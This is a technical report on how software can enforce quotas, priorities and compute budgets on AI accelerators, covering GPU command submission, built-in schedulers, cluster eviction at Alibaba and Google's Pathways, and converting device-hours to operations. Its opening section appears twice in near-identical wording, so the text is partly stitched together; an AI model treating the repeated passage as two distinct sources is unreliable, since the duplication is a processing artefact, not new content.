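# Enforcing compute budgets and priorities on AI accelerators in software

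## How work reaches an accelerator and what can be limited

An AI accelerator is a chip that runs AI computations for a host computer. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most familiar kind; tensor processing units (TPUs) and neural processing units (NPUs) do similar work in data centres, laptops and phones. The host sends work to the chip, and schedulers in the chip's circuits and firmware (vendor code that runs on small controllers inside the accelerator) pick what runs next. The operating system, which makes this decision on an ordinary processor, often has no part in it on an accelerator. This is fast, but it gives operators little control. A cloud company that rents one GPU to several customers may want to cap each customer's share. A carmaker wants the pedestrian detector to run before the voice assistant, and a laboratory's managers may want to limit the total computation that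 one project uses.

Whether software on the host can impose such limits anyway depends on where it can get between a workload and the chip.

### The path of one command

A program on the host sends work to an accelerator, such as an NVIDIA GPU, in units called commands. A command might launch a kernel or copy memory. In this report, "kernel" means a program that runs on the accelerator, and "operating-system kernel" means the core of the host's operating system. Commands come in long runs. *XSched* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes one pass through a neural network as a copy of the input onto the GPU, then hundreds or thousands of kernels, then a copy of the result back. The host launches all of these without waiting for each to finish.

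Before a program can send commands to an accelerator, it needs a hardware queue from which the accelerator takes them. NVIDIA calls this queue a channel. *VUDA* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program gets one. The program's driver library requests a channel from the privileged part of the driver, which runs in the operating-system kernel. The kernel driver places the channel in a time-slice group and adds the group to the runlist, a list that the GPU's own scheduler works through. The operating system can therefore observe the creation of every queue and can refuse to create one.

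*Demystifying NVIDIA GPU Internals to Enable Reliable GPU Management* presents a tool that disables a program's channels from outside that program. Bakita and Anderson disabled every channel of a running task and then tried to launch kernels and copies through various programming interfaces. Nothing completed until they re-enabled the channels.

Once the channel exists, the application submits work through a user-space driver, a library that runs inside its own process with no special rights. NVIDIA's programming interface, CUDA, comes with one. According to NVIDIA's hardware reference for its Volta generation, such a driver writes the commands into memory and then writes a short entry that points to them. It moves a pointer forward to show that the entry is new, then writes the channel's number to a register on the GPU, a step called the "doorbell". An interception layer is software that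 catches the application's calls to the driver and decides when to pass them on. Until the doorbell write, only the application and any such layer can see and delay the command.

The remaining steps happen on the chip. When the channel's time-slice group gets its turn, the GPU's front end fetches the new entry, reads the commands it points to and sends them to the right engine, either the compute engine or one of several copy engines. A unit called the compute work distributor then breaks the kernel into thread blocks and assigns them to the streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the many small processors that make up an NVIDIA GPU. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *gpu_ext*, describe this stage as invisible and uncontrollable from the host. They had to insert measuring code into the kernels to observe it. In one workload they found 382 threads on one SM and 3 on another, a 127-to-1 imbalance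 that no host software had set.

To signal to the host that work has finished, the user-space driver adds a final command that makes the GPU write an agreed number to an agreed place in memory, where the program checks for it. A launch is therefore visible to the host mainly when the submitting process has requested such a signal.

### Launches that the operating system does not see

The operating system is deliberately kept out of the middle of this path. A system call, which hands control from a program to the operating-system kernel, takes time, and a neural network may need thousands of launches a second. In *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) explain that NVIDIA's user-space driver maps part of the GPU's register space into the application's memory so that it can ring the doorbell without a system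 call. Bakita and Anderson report that the queue is mapped in the same way, and note that this makes GPU kernel launches hard to monitor.

AMD offers both arrangements. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *MicroEngine Scheduler (MES)*, AMD's Linux graphics driver currently defaults to the older model, in which each submission goes through a system call and the driver places the commands on a queue that it controls. The newer model gives applications their own queues. According to the kernel documentation's *User Mode Queues*, an application creates such a queue with one system call and needs none to submit work afterwards. The GPU can also submit work to itself, in which case no code on the host handles the launch. Because the operating system no longer sees each submission, it can be slow to notice problems. For most user queues, the same document says, the driver will usually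 detect a hung queue only when some other event, such as a need to move memory, forces it to access the queue. Where the hardware supports both models, an administrator can choose between them with a driver setting, so how much the operating system sees depends partly on configuration.

Windows is moving the same way. Microsoft's *user mode work submission* describes a feature still under development as of Windows 11 version 24H2, and states that the privileged driver "isn't involved or aware when work is submitted". Windows still needs to track whether a queue has work outstanding, so the user-space driver is supposed to update a counter just before each submission. Because code in the tenant's own process updates it, the counter is adequate for power management but weak evidence against a tenant with a reason to cheat. Microsoft also expects the feature to help inside virtual machines,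 because the driver there can reach the GPU without sending a message to the host. The cloud operator therefore can't see when work is submitted either.

Launches can still be observed in principle, because an application needs the privileged driver to map the doorbell into its memory. Yan and colleagues used this dependence. They altered NVIDIA's open-source operating-system driver so that doorbell writes landed in an ordinary page of memory, and set a debugging watchpoint on the address. Each write then stopped the process and trapped into the operating-system kernel, which read the new commands before passing the value on to the real doorbell. They built this to study the driver, not to restrict its users, but code that can pause a submission to read it could presumably pause it for longer. Each submission would then have to go through the kernel, which direct submission is meant to avoid.

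The operating system can also stop whole queues, even when it cannot see the individual launches in them. When Windows suspends a context (the accelerator's record of one process, with its own address space and state), the privileged driver removes all of that context's queues from the hardware scheduler's list. The application can still write commands and ring the doorbell, but the GPU does not process the commands until Windows resumes the context.

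### Pending, in-flight and running

How quickly a limit takes effect depends on how far the commands have progressed. Shen and colleagues sort unfinished commands into three states. A pending command is one the application has submitted but host software has not yet launched. An in-flight command is in the hardware queue, and a running command is executing.

Suppose a program has launched 200 one-millisecond kernels when urgent work arrives. If the host can only withhold pending commands, the urgent work may have to wait up to 200 milliseconds for everything already launched. If the host can also switch off the hardware queue, the urgent work waits only for the current kernel to finish, which takes at most a millisecond. If the chip can interrupt a running kernel and restore it later, the wait is even shorter and doesn't depend on the kernel's length. All three are forms of preemption, which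 means stopping or holding back one workload so that another can run.

Whether commands spend much time in the pending state depends partly on the software that manages them. An ordinary CUDA program launches its commands as soon as it can, so they are in flight almost at once, before anything outside the process can reorder them. XSched and similar systems keep commands pending by holding them in a buffer on the host and releasing a few at a time.

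### What the built-in schedulers do

Once an accelerator has received commands, it handles them mostly by two policies. The first, which applies within a single hardware queue, is first come, first served. The queue is a ring buffer, and the accelerator takes entries in the order the driver wrote them. Shen and colleagues found this policy built into NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, TPUs, and Intel and Huawei Ascend NPUs, among others. It is simple and wastes little, but it ignores urgency. When they tested a video-conferencing program on an Intel NPU, the slowest responses of the background-replacement task became more than 20 times slower when a speech-to-text task shared the chip.

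Programmers can run into this rule without knowing that a shared queue exists. CUDA lets a program divide its work into "streams" that are supposed to be independent. Bakita and Anderson launched four kernels into each of nine streams on a GTX 1060, a consumer GPU. Eight streams started almost immediately, but the ninth waited until all of the first stream's work had been sent to the SMs, even though parts of the GPU were free. CUDA creates only eight compute channels per context by default, so the ninth stream had to queue behind another. With nine channels, all nine streams ran together.

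GPUs commonly switch between processes by round-robin scheduling. Each process has its own context, and the scheduler gives each context in turn a time slice, the period for which it may use the accelerator before the hardware switches to another. At a switch, the GPU saves the state of one context to memory and loads the state of the next. *GCAPS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier measurements of 50 to 750 microseconds per switch and reports similar figures from its own tests on NVIDIA's embedded GPUs. Most of that time is spent saving the very large register files and flushing caches.

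Under round-robin, a command's worst-case wait grows with the number of busy contexts. With four busy contexts and two-millisecond slices, a command that just misses its turn waits for three other slices and four switches, which takes between 6.2 and 9 milliseconds. With forty contexts, the wait is 78 milliseconds before counting the switches. Round-robin also divides time among contexts rather than among tenants (users whose workloads run on a machine that someone else administers). Wang and colleagues observed equal slices for all processes on the driver they studied, so a tenant who starts three busy processes beside another tenant's one will get about three quarters of the GPU. Xu and colleagues found that CUDA and the graphics interface Vulkan put their work in separate time-slice groups by default, so a single process that uses both can hold two places in the rotation.

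AMD's scheduling firmware is somewhat more capable. When there are more user queues than hardware slots, it moves queues in and out according to priority and time quanta. But the application itself chooses a queue's priority when creating it, so the priority is closer to a request than to a limit.

### Why the scheduler is called opaque

NVIDIA's user-space driver is closed, and even the encoding of its GPU instructions is secret, as Bakita and Anderson note. Outsiders have pieced together most of what they know about the scheduling rules from patents, open-source drivers and experiments, and mistakes can have serious consequences. Bakita and Anderson examined three published methods for guaranteeing response times on GPUs in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, and found that each rested on a false assumption. One method assumed that the GPU's copy engines never interfere with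 each other. They sometimes do, and work can then take longer than the guaranteed worst case.

Wang and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's profiling tool, Nsight Systems, does not report context switches. A kernel that spent half its time waiting for other processes therefore looks like a slow kernel. The driver's default scheduling also ignores the operating system's priorities.

Wang and colleagues also found no interface that let users set the length of a time slice or the priority of a context. This varies by product. NVIDIA's *Tegra GPU Scheduling Improvements*, written for its DRIVE automotive platform, describes a library that lets a privileged application set both for other programs. Some of the opacity therefore comes from what the vendor chooses to expose, and a new driver release could change it. Shen and colleagues give a reason for putting policy in software that would hold after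 any release. A scheduler on the chip has little room and little time to decide, and it lacks information, such as deadlines, that only the host has. This seems to me the better argument, because secrecy is a reason to distrust the built-in scheduler but doesn't by itself show that the host would do better.

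## How work reaches an accelerator and what can be limited

An AI accelerator is a chip that runs AI computations for a host computer. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most familiar kind; tensor processing units (TPUs) and neural processing units (NPUs) do similar work in data centres, laptops and phones. The host sends work to the chip, and schedulers in the chip's circuits and firmware (vendor code that runs on controllers inside the accelerator) pick what runs next. The operating system, which makes this decision on an ordinary processor, often has no part in it on an accelerator. This arrangement is fast, but it gives operators little control. A cloud company that rents one GPU to several customers may want to cap each customer's share. A carmaker wants the pedestrian detector to run before the voice assistant, and a laboratory may want to limit the total computation that one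 project uses.

Whether software on the host can impose such limits anyway depends on where it can get between a workload and the chip.

### The path of one command

A program can ask an accelerator, such as an NVIDIA GPU, to run a kernel, which is a program that runs on the accelerator. The core of the host's operating system is also usually called a kernel, so it is always the "operating-system kernel" in this report. A command is one unit of work sent to the chip, such as a kernel launch or a memory copy. Programs send commands in long sequences. *XSched* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes one pass through a neural network as a copy of the input onto the GPU, then hundreds or thousands of kernels, then a copy of the result back. The host launches these without waiting for each to finish.

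Before a program can send commands to an accelerator, it needs a hardware queue from which the accelerator takes them. NVIDIA calls this queue a channel. *VUDA* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program gets one. The program's driver library requests a channel from the privileged part of the driver, which runs in the operating-system kernel. This kernel driver places the channel in a time-slice group and adds the group to the runlist, a list that the GPU's own scheduler works through. The operating system therefore handles the creation of every queue and can refuse to create one.

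Bakita and Anderson, in *Demystifying NVIDIA GPU Internals to Enable Reliable GPU Management*, wrote a tool that can disable a program's channels from outside that program. They disabled every channel of a task and then tried to launch kernels and copies through various programming interfaces. None of the kernels or copies completed until they re-enabled the channels.

Once the channel exists, an application submits work through a user-space driver, a library that runs inside the application's own process with no special rights. CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface, comes with one. NVIDIA's hardware reference for its Volta generation lists the steps such a driver takes. It writes the commands into memory, writes a short entry that points to them, moves a pointer forward to show that the entry is new, and writes the channel's number to a register on the GPU. That last write is called the "doorbell".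 Until then, the application can see and delay its own command. So can an interception layer, which is software that catches the application's calls to the driver and decides when to pass them on, but normally no other software is involved.

The rest happens on the chip. When the channel's time-slice group gets its turn, the GPU's front end fetches the new entry, reads the commands it points to and sends them to the compute engine or one of several copy engines. A unit called the compute work distributor then assigns the kernel's thread blocks to the streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the many small processors that make up an NVIDIA GPU. In *gpu_ext*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this stage invisible and uncontrollable from the host. Using their own tracing code, they found 382 threads on one SM and 3 on another in the same workload, an imbalance of 127 to 1.

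The user-space driver adds a final command that makes the GPU write a preset number to a preset location in memory. The program on the host checks that location for the number to detect that the work has finished. The submitting process controls where these markers go.

### Launches that the operating system does not see

The middle of this path bypasses the operating system by design, because a system call, in which a program hands control to the operating-system kernel, takes time, and one pass through a network can need thousands of launches. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, explain that NVIDIA's user-space driver maps part of the GPU's register space into the application's memory so that it can ring the doorbell without a system call. Bakita and Anderson report that the queue itself is also mapped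 into the application's memory, which they say makes launches hard to monitor.

AMD offers both arrangements. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *MicroEngine Scheduler (MES)*, AMD's Linux graphics driver currently defaults to the older model, in which each submission goes through a system call and the privileged driver places the commands on a queue that it controls. The Linux kernel documentation's *User Mode Queues* describes the newer model, in which an application creates its own queue with a system call and needs none to submit work afterwards. The GPU can also submit work to itself, in which case no host code handles the launch. The driver has less visibility under this model. For most user queues, according to the same document, it will usually detect a hung queue only when some other event, such as a need to move memory, forces it to interact with the queue. Where the hardware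 supports both models, an administrator can choose between them with a driver setting, so the driver's visibility depends partly on configuration.

Windows is moving the same way. Microsoft's *user mode work submission* describes a feature, still under development as of Windows 11 version 24H2, in which the privileged driver "isn't involved or aware when work is submitted". Windows still needs to know whether a queue has work outstanding, so the user-space driver is supposed to update a counter just before each submission. Code in the tenant's own process reports this count, so it is adequate for housekeeping but weak evidence against someone with a reason to cheat. Microsoft also expects the feature to help inside virtual machines, because the driver there can reach the GPU without sending a message to the host. A cloud operator would then no longer see when work is submitted.

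Software can still observe launches in principle, because an application needs the privileged driver to map the doorbell into its memory. Yan and colleagues altered NVIDIA's open-source operating-system driver so that doorbell writes went to an ordinary page of memory, and set a debugging watchpoint on the address. Each write then stopped the process and trapped into the operating-system kernel, which read the new commands before passing the value on to the real doorbell. They built this to study the driver, but code that can pause a submission to read it could presumably pause it for longer to enforce a limit. Doing so would bring back the detour through the kernel that direct submission exists to avoid.

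The operating system can also stop whole queues, even if it sees none of the individual launches. When Windows suspends a context (the accelerator's record of one process, with its own address space and state), the privileged driver removes all of that context's queues from the hardware scheduler's list. The application can still write commands and ring the doorbell, but the GPU does not process them until Windows resumes the context.

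### Pending, in-flight and running

How quickly a limit takes effect depends on how far the commands have got. Shen and colleagues sort unfinished commands into three states. A pending command has not yet been launched by software on the host, an in-flight command is in the hardware queue, and a running command is executing.

Suppose a program has launched 200 kernels of one millisecond each when urgent work arrives. If the host can only hold back commands it hasn't launched yet, the urgent work may have to wait for everything already launched, up to 200 milliseconds. If the host can also switch off the hardware queue, the urgent work waits only for the current kernel to finish, which takes at most a millisecond. If the chip can interrupt a running kernel and restore it later, the wait is even shorter and doesn't depend on the kernel's length. All three are forms of preemption, which means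 stopping or holding back one workload so that another can run.

An ordinary CUDA program launches its commands as soon as it can, so they spend almost no time pending. Nothing outside the process gets a chance to reorder them before they are in flight. XSched keeps commands pending by holding them in a buffer on the host and releasing them a few at a time.

### What the built-in schedulers do

An accelerator usually takes entries from each hardware queue, a ring buffer, in the order the driver wrote them, regardless of urgency. Shen and colleagues list NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, TPUs, Intel NPUs, and Huawei Ascend NPUs among the chips that work this way. In their test of a video-conferencing program on an Intel NPU, the slowest responses of the background-replacement task took over 20 times as long when a speech-to-text task shared the chip.

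Programmers can run into this rule without knowing that their work shares a queue. CUDA lets a program divide its work into "streams" that are supposed to be independent. Bakita and Anderson launched four kernels into each of nine streams on a GTX 1060, a consumer GPU. Eight streams started almost immediately. The ninth waited until all of the first stream's work had been sent to the SMs, because CUDA had created only eight compute channels, its default, and the ninth stream shared a channel with the first. With nine channels, all nine streams ran together.

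Processes that share a GPU commonly take turns. Each process has its own context, and a round-robin scheduler gives each context a time slice, the period for which it may use the GPU before the hardware switches to another. At a switch, the GPU saves the state of one context to memory and loads the state of the next. *GCAPS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier measurement of 50 to 750 microseconds per switch and reports similar results from its own tests on NVIDIA's embedded GPUs. Most of that time is spent saving the GPU's large register files and flushing its caches.

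Under turn-taking, a command can wait longer as more contexts become busy. With four busy contexts and two-millisecond slices, a command that just misses its turn waits for three other slices and four switches, which takes between 6.2 and 9 milliseconds. With forty contexts, the wait is 78 milliseconds before counting the switches. The policy also divides time among contexts, not among tenants (users whose workloads run on a machine that someone else administers). Wang and colleagues observed equal slices for all processes on the driver they studied, so a tenant who starts three busy processes beside a rival's one will get about three quarters of the GPU's time. Even a single process can hold two places in the rotation if it uses both CUDA and the graphics interface Vulkan, because Xu and colleagues found that the two put their work in separate time-slice groups by default.

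AMD's scheduling firmware does somewhat more. When there are more user queues than hardware slots, it moves queues in and out according to priority and time quanta. But the application chooses the priority when it creates a queue, so the priority is closer to a request than a limit.

### Why researchers call the scheduler opaque

Part of the complaint is that NVIDIA's user-space driver is closed and even the encoding of its GPU instructions is secret, as Bakita and Anderson note. Outsiders have had to infer the scheduling rules from patents, open-source drivers and experiments, and mistakes can be serious. Bakita and Anderson examined three published approaches to providing the guaranteed GPU response times that a self-driving car needs, and found a false assumption in each. One assumed that the GPU's copy engines never interfere with each other. They sometimes do, so response times can exceed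 the guaranteed maximum.

Wang and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's profiling tool, Nsight Systems, does not report context switches, so a kernel that spent half its time waiting for other processes looks the same as a slow one. The driver's default scheduling also ignores the operating system's priorities.

Wang and colleagues also found no interface through which a user could set the length of a time slice or the priority of a context. This varies by product, though. NVIDIA's *Tegra GPU Scheduling Improvements*, written for its DRIVE automotive platform, describes a library that lets a privileged application set time slices for other programs. Some of the opacity is therefore the vendor's choice, and a new driver release could remove it. Shen and colleagues give a reason for putting policy in software that would still apply after such a release. A scheduler on the chip has few resources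 and little time to decide, and it lacks information such as deadlines, which the host can supply. This is probably a better argument than secrecy, which is a reason to distrust the built-in scheduler but doesn't show that the host would do the job better.

### Quota, priority and compute budget

"Limiting" a workload can mean different things. A quota limits its share of an accelerator over a period. A priority is a rule about whose work runs first, and is judged by how long urgent work has to wait. A compute budget limits the total computation a workload may use, measured in device-hours or arithmetic operations (FLOP).

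Suppose an NPU serves commands strictly in order and has two users, a training job and a chat service. The operator gives the training job a quota of half of every second and a budget of 100 device-hours, and promises that chat requests will never wait more than 10 milliseconds. The training job runs one 500-millisecond kernel each second, which exactly meets its quota. But a chat request that arrives just after the kernel starts will wait nearly half a second, about fifty times the promised limit. After 200 hours the job has used up its budget, and if it keeps running, it exceeds the budget while still meeting its quota. If the job instead splits its work into 5-millisecond kernels and yields whenever a chat request arrives, the operator keeps its promise to the chat service, but on a quiet night the job uses the whole chip and exceeds its quota.

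A quota requires a meter over a short window, and a priority requires a fast way to hold work back. A budget requires a running total that survives restarts and covers every chip the workload uses. First-come, first-served and round-robin scheduling do not keep such a total. The budget's unit also matters, because the same number of device-hours can represent different amounts of computation. On a chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, 100 device-hours come to 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP at full speed and 1.44 × 10^20 at 40 per cent of it. A clock on the host can roughly measure device-hours, but counting FLOP requires knowing what the kernels did on the SMs, which the host cannot see.

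### Whom a limit has to hold

A cooperative tenant runs its software as supplied and does not try to bypass limits. It may be greedy or badly written, but it calls the vendor's library in the normal way, so an interception layer inside its process will catch every launch. Most research on GPU scheduling assumes a cooperative tenant, usually without saying so.

A hostile tenant has no administrator rights but writes its own code, on the host and on the chip. It can bypass the library because the queue and the doorbell are already in its memory. Yan and colleagues issued copy commands to a GPU without going through CUDA, though they did so for benchmarking and on a machine they controlled. The privileged driver can restrict a hostile tenant because it creates the queues and can take them away. AMD's Linux driver also keeps the values that signal finished work in memory that a user queue can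 read but not write, so that a tenant cannot forge them. This protects the system's integrity but does not stop a tenant from using too much of the chip.

The machine owner has administrator rights over the host and physical possession of the accelerator, so an owner could undo any driver modification that lets researchers monitor or control a GPU. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their design trusts the administrators who load scheduling policies, though it treats the policies themselves as possibly buggy. That suits a cloud company that wants to control its customers but is useless for controlling the cloud company itself. Limits on an owner have to be in the silicon or in the firmware, which the chip will usually accept only with the vendor's signature. Someone who rents an entire machine with administrator rights can't open the case but can replace the driver as freely as an owner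 can.

### What "without hardware support" can mean

Claims that software can limit an accelerator "without hardware support" are hard to compare because the phrase has at least three senses. In the strictest sense, the chip has no preemption feature, and the host can only launch a command and wait for it to finish. Shen and colleagues say that all accelerators let the host do this, and their basic method, which withholds pending commands, needs nothing more.

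A looser sense allows any feature that chips already ship with, such as time slices, interrupts, or a controller that can stall a queue. The set of allowed features changes with each release. For example, Intel published NPU firmware that can stall a queue, and Shen and colleagues then modified the driver so that the host could use it. The loosest sense excludes only hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are governance features built into a chip or its firmware to report or limit how the chip is used, even against its owner's wishes. A system that sets time slices through the driver is "without hardware support" in this sense, although it relies heavily on hardware that the vendor added for multitasking.

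Even enforcement that is "in software" in the strictest sense depends at least on the hardware's memory protection when the tenant is hostile. Withholding a command works only if the tenant cannot reach the hardware queue by another route, and address translation in the processor and the accelerator blocks that route.

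## Granting and withdrawing whole accelerators

The bluntest way to limit a workload is to decide which accelerators it gets and for how long, because a tenant without a device has no queue or doorbell through which to submit commands. In a data centre, a program called a cluster scheduler makes these decisions. It takes requests from many users, assigns devices to their jobs, records the device-hours, and can end a job to free its devices. It does not handle individual commands, so it hardly matters that the chip's own scheduler is opaque.

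*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of such a scheduler in use at Alibaba Serverless Infrastructure (ASI), a shared cluster from which 81 of the company's departments rent computing. Its six-month trace covers 14 million jobs and 155,410 GPUs, from NVIDIA and other vendors, on 37,707 machines. The trace records what each job requested, its priority, how long it waited and how long it ran, along with each running task's processor, memory and GPU use, sampled every 20 seconds. It leaves out the pre-training of the largest foundation models, which typically runs on dedicated clusters, so it is a better guide to everyday commercial work than to the runs a government might want to cap. But the largest generative AI job in the trace still used over 2,000 high-end GPUs at once and more than 800,000 GPU-hours in total.

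### Admission and priority

On ASI, a user specifies how many GPUs, processor cores and other resources a job needs, and nearly always names a GPU model. The scheduler refuses any request that exceeds the tenant's quota. Otherwise it looks for machines with enough free GPUs and starts the job in containers, which are isolated packages that hold a program and its files. ASI manages the containers with a customised version of Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running containers across many machines.

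A cluster quota of this kind caps how many GPUs a tenant can hold at one time, but not for how long, and it doesn't guarantee that the GPUs will be available. Li and colleagues tested how many jobs that each needed 128 A100 GPUs the cluster could fit. It had room for eight if the GPUs could be anywhere in the cluster, but for none if each job's GPUs had to be under the same network switch. Users often request this placement for jobs that communicate heavily.

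Each job on ASI also has a priority class, which the user chooses. High-priority jobs cost more, but the scheduler does not evict them. It may evict low-priority jobs, also called spot jobs, when a high-priority job needs their GPUs. Only the price discourages users from marking every job high-priority. About 94% of training jobs were high-priority, as were nearly all jobs that answer live requests. Batch jobs such as model evaluation, where nobody is waiting for an answer, were almost all low-priority.

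High-priority jobs are safe from eviction, so a new one may still have to wait if others have filled the cluster. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a month of records from a production cluster of 10,365 GPUs, tasks needing eight GPUs waited a median of 4.8 hours.

### Eviction without the kernel's cooperation

SpotGPU is Alibaba's system for running and evicting spot jobs. When a high-priority job needs GPUs that a spot job is using, software on the machine sends the spot job SIGTERM, a standard signal for requesting that a process exit. The spot job then has up to 60 seconds to run its own shutdown code, which might save its work. If the job is still running after that, the system sends SIGKILL, which a program cannot catch or ignore. Evictions took 13 seconds on average, and fewer than 5% needed SIGKILL.

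Eviction doesn't require the kernels on the GPU to check for a stop request or reach a convenient stopping point. Once the operating system has ended the process, the privileged driver can remove its context and queues, and anything the job had stored only in GPU memory is lost. Pausing a kernel and resuming it later is much harder, because the chip has to save the kernel's state. Eviction doesn't require this, so it also suits TPUs, whose kernels can't be interrupted and resumed.

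Eviction works well for enforcing a budget but poorly when urgent work must start quickly, because a hostile tenant who ignores the first signal can gain up to a minute. On 64 GPUs, that is slightly more than one device-hour, a small overrun for most budgets. But if the operator has promised to start urgent work within 10 milliseconds, a minute is 6,000 times too long.

Eviction is software running on the host, so the machine's owner can disable it. A tenant with administrator rights on a rented machine could disable it too, and the provider would then have to cut the machine's power or network connection from outside.

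SpotGPU also uses GPUs that high-priority users have reserved but don't currently need. A user can mark a task as "Standby" for a few hours in return for a rebate. The system then replaces the task's main process with a sleep command, which frees the GPU for a spot job while keeping the container ready. When the user wants the GPU back, the system evicts the spot job and restarts the original process. Standby capacity peaked at about 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight, and spot jobs used 90% of it on average. Because the tenant who reserved a GPU may not be the one computing on it, a scheduler that enforces compute budgets has to charge the tenant whose job ran.

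### The cost in lost work

Software can withdraw a device without the job's cooperation, but it usually needs that cooperation to preserve the job's work. Most long jobs regularly write a checkpoint, a copy of their state from which they can restart. An evicted job loses the work it has done since its last checkpoint. Li and colleagues measure this loss as the number of GPUs multiplied by the time since that checkpoint.

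Suppose a high-priority job needs four GPUs and could go on either of two machines. The first is running one four-GPU spot job that last saved its state 50 minutes ago, so evicting it would waste 200 GPU-minutes. The second is running a pair of two-GPU jobs that saved their state 10 and 30 minutes ago, so evicting both would waste 20 + 60 = 80 GPU-minutes. SpotGPU would choose the second machine, even though that interrupts two jobs instead of one. Li and colleagues found that their scheduler cut the completion time of low-priority tasks by 24% compared with a version that randomly chose which jobs to evict and ignored where evictions had happened before.

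Restarting a killed training run can take longer than redoing the steps it lost. Google's *What happens when one machine dies* describes a run on 48 TPU chips in which the engineers killed one worker without warning. They did this to imitate a hardware failure, but a SIGKILL from a scheduler is just as abrupt. The run had reached step 3,388 and its last complete checkpoint was from step 3,300, so it lost 88 steps, or about 14 seconds of training. It completed its next step about 1 minute 50 seconds after the kill. Waiting for a replacement worker took about 50 seconds of that time, and loading the checkpoint took only 5.4 seconds.

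This was a favourable case, because the model was small and the engineers had set the run to save a checkpoint every 100 steps. By default, the training library saves one every 10,000 steps, which at the same speed would put up to 27 minutes of work at risk. Saving more often reduces this loss but takes time and storage bandwidth.

Evictions are also common. Duan and colleagues found an average eviction rate of about 49.5% for spot tasks over four weeks, with a peak of 93.5% in the late morning. Their scheduler forecasts each department's demand and adjusts the spot quota to match, which reduced evictions by 33%. They mention that when a provider evicts a spot task before its guaranteed time is up, it cannot charge for the time used. An operator who calculated compute budgets from invoices would therefore miss that computation.

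### Allocated GPUs are not always busy

Li and colleagues report that SpotGPU raised ASI's average GPU allocation from 68% to 93%. The first figure counts only the GPUs held by high-priority jobs and the second adds those held by low-priority jobs, so they don't compare the cluster before and after SpotGPU. The true gain could be smaller than 25 percentage points, because some users of spot jobs might have paid full price if there had been no cheaper class. The increase also varied by GPU model, from 87% to 97% for the older A10 and from 43% to 90% for one non-NVIDIA model.

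Allocation only means that a job has claimed the GPU. Among jobs serving live requests, median SM utilisation was 6%. An operator could assign nearly every GPU in the cluster and still leave most of the cluster's computing capacity idle.

ASI's users rarely put several jobs on one GPU, although that would be the obvious remedy. Users requested a fraction of a GPU for about 15% of tasks, and these tasks accounted for only about 2% of the GPUs requested. In a trace from 2020, the figures were 81% and 45%. Duan and colleagues found the same change on their cluster, where almost every request in 2024 was for whole GPUs. Li and colleagues attribute this to interference between jobs on the same GPU, which isolates them less well than an ordinary processor does, and to large generative models, which leave little memory for a second job. Dividing one chip between tenants is a separate problem, but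 most tenants on clusters like these already request whole devices.

### Pathways and proportional shares

ASI's scheduler typically assigns a GPU for hours at a time. A central controller can also stay involved after a job has started. *Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system at Google that did this for TPUs. The user's program runs on an ordinary computer and sends compiled computations to Pathways, which runs them on groups of connected TPUs called islands. Each island has one scheduler that orders all of its computations.

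TPUs need this common order because they run one kernel at a time and cannot interrupt it. Suppose programs A and B both run across the same two chips. If the first chip starts a kernel from A while the second starts one from B, each kernel may wait for data from its counterpart on the other chip, which can't start, and both programs hang. A single scheduler avoids this by starting the same program on both chips.

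The same scheduler can also divide the TPUs' time between clients. In one test, Barham and colleagues had four clients share the TPUs in the ratio 1:1:1:1 and then 1:2:4:8. With the second ratio, the smallest client gets about 7% of the time and the largest gets 53%. In a related test, they found that switching between clients did not reduce throughput, at least when all the programs' data fitted in the TPUs' memory together.

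This shows that a central controller can give TPU programs proportional shares, but it is weak evidence that the shares would hold against a hostile tenant. The paper's implementation ran computations in order of arrival, and priorities and resource accounting were still only planned. A client could also exceed its share for a while by submitting a very long kernel, since TPU kernels can't be interrupted and, as Barham and colleagues note, can run for far longer than GPU kernels.

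Google now uses Pathways to train its Gemini models and offers it to cloud customers, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Pathways on Cloud*. Virtualization Review (2026) lists it among the software for the TPU 8t, a training chip that Google announced in April 2026. The 2022 paper described taking TPUs back without the program's cooperation only as a plan, but Google Cloud's *Resilient training with Pathways* describes a working method. When an eviction notice arrives, Pathways saves the job's state to storage and later resumes the job, without the user having to write any code for this. Pathways can't save and resume jobs that keep state in Python code on the TPU machines, so it shuts them down.

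The same guide explains how to use Kubernetes priority classes to let an urgent job displace a less urgent one. Neither guide mentions the proportional shares used in the 2022 test. Customers also set up the Pathways resource manager in their own clusters, so it can limit their jobs but can't impose limits on the customers themselves.

### Device-hours and operations

To convert its record of device-hours into arithmetic operations, a cluster scheduler needs to know each job's utilisation, which here means the fraction of the chip's peak arithmetic rate that the job achieves:

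operations = chips × peak rate × utilisation × seconds

If a job runs for 24 hours on 64 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second, then at 40% utilisation it performs 64 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 2.2 × 10^21 operations. At 20% it performs 1.1 × 10^21, and at 60% it performs 3.3 × 10^21. The scheduler would record 1,536 device-hours in every case, although the job does three times as much computation at 60% as at 20%. If the budget were instead 2.2 × 10^21 operations, the job would use it up in 16 hours at 60% and in 48 hours at 20%.

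Adjusting for the type of chip doesn't solve this, because a device-hour on the same chip can contain more computation after a software update. One of ASI's non-NVIDIA chips has a peak rate of 203 trillion operations per second, against 148 trillion for NVIDIA's H20. But when Alibaba first installed it, it ran generative models at only 80% of the H20's performance, because important kernels did not suit the hardware. Alibaba then improved the software, and the chip caught up with the H20.

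An operator who wants a firm limit can count every device-hour at the chip's peak rate. If that rate is the one for the chip's fastest number format, the 64-chip job can't perform more than about 5.5 × 10^21 operations in a day, whatever its kernels do and even if the tenant lies about the workload. The disadvantage is that a job running at 40% of the peak rate will be stopped after doing only 40% of the computation it was allowed.

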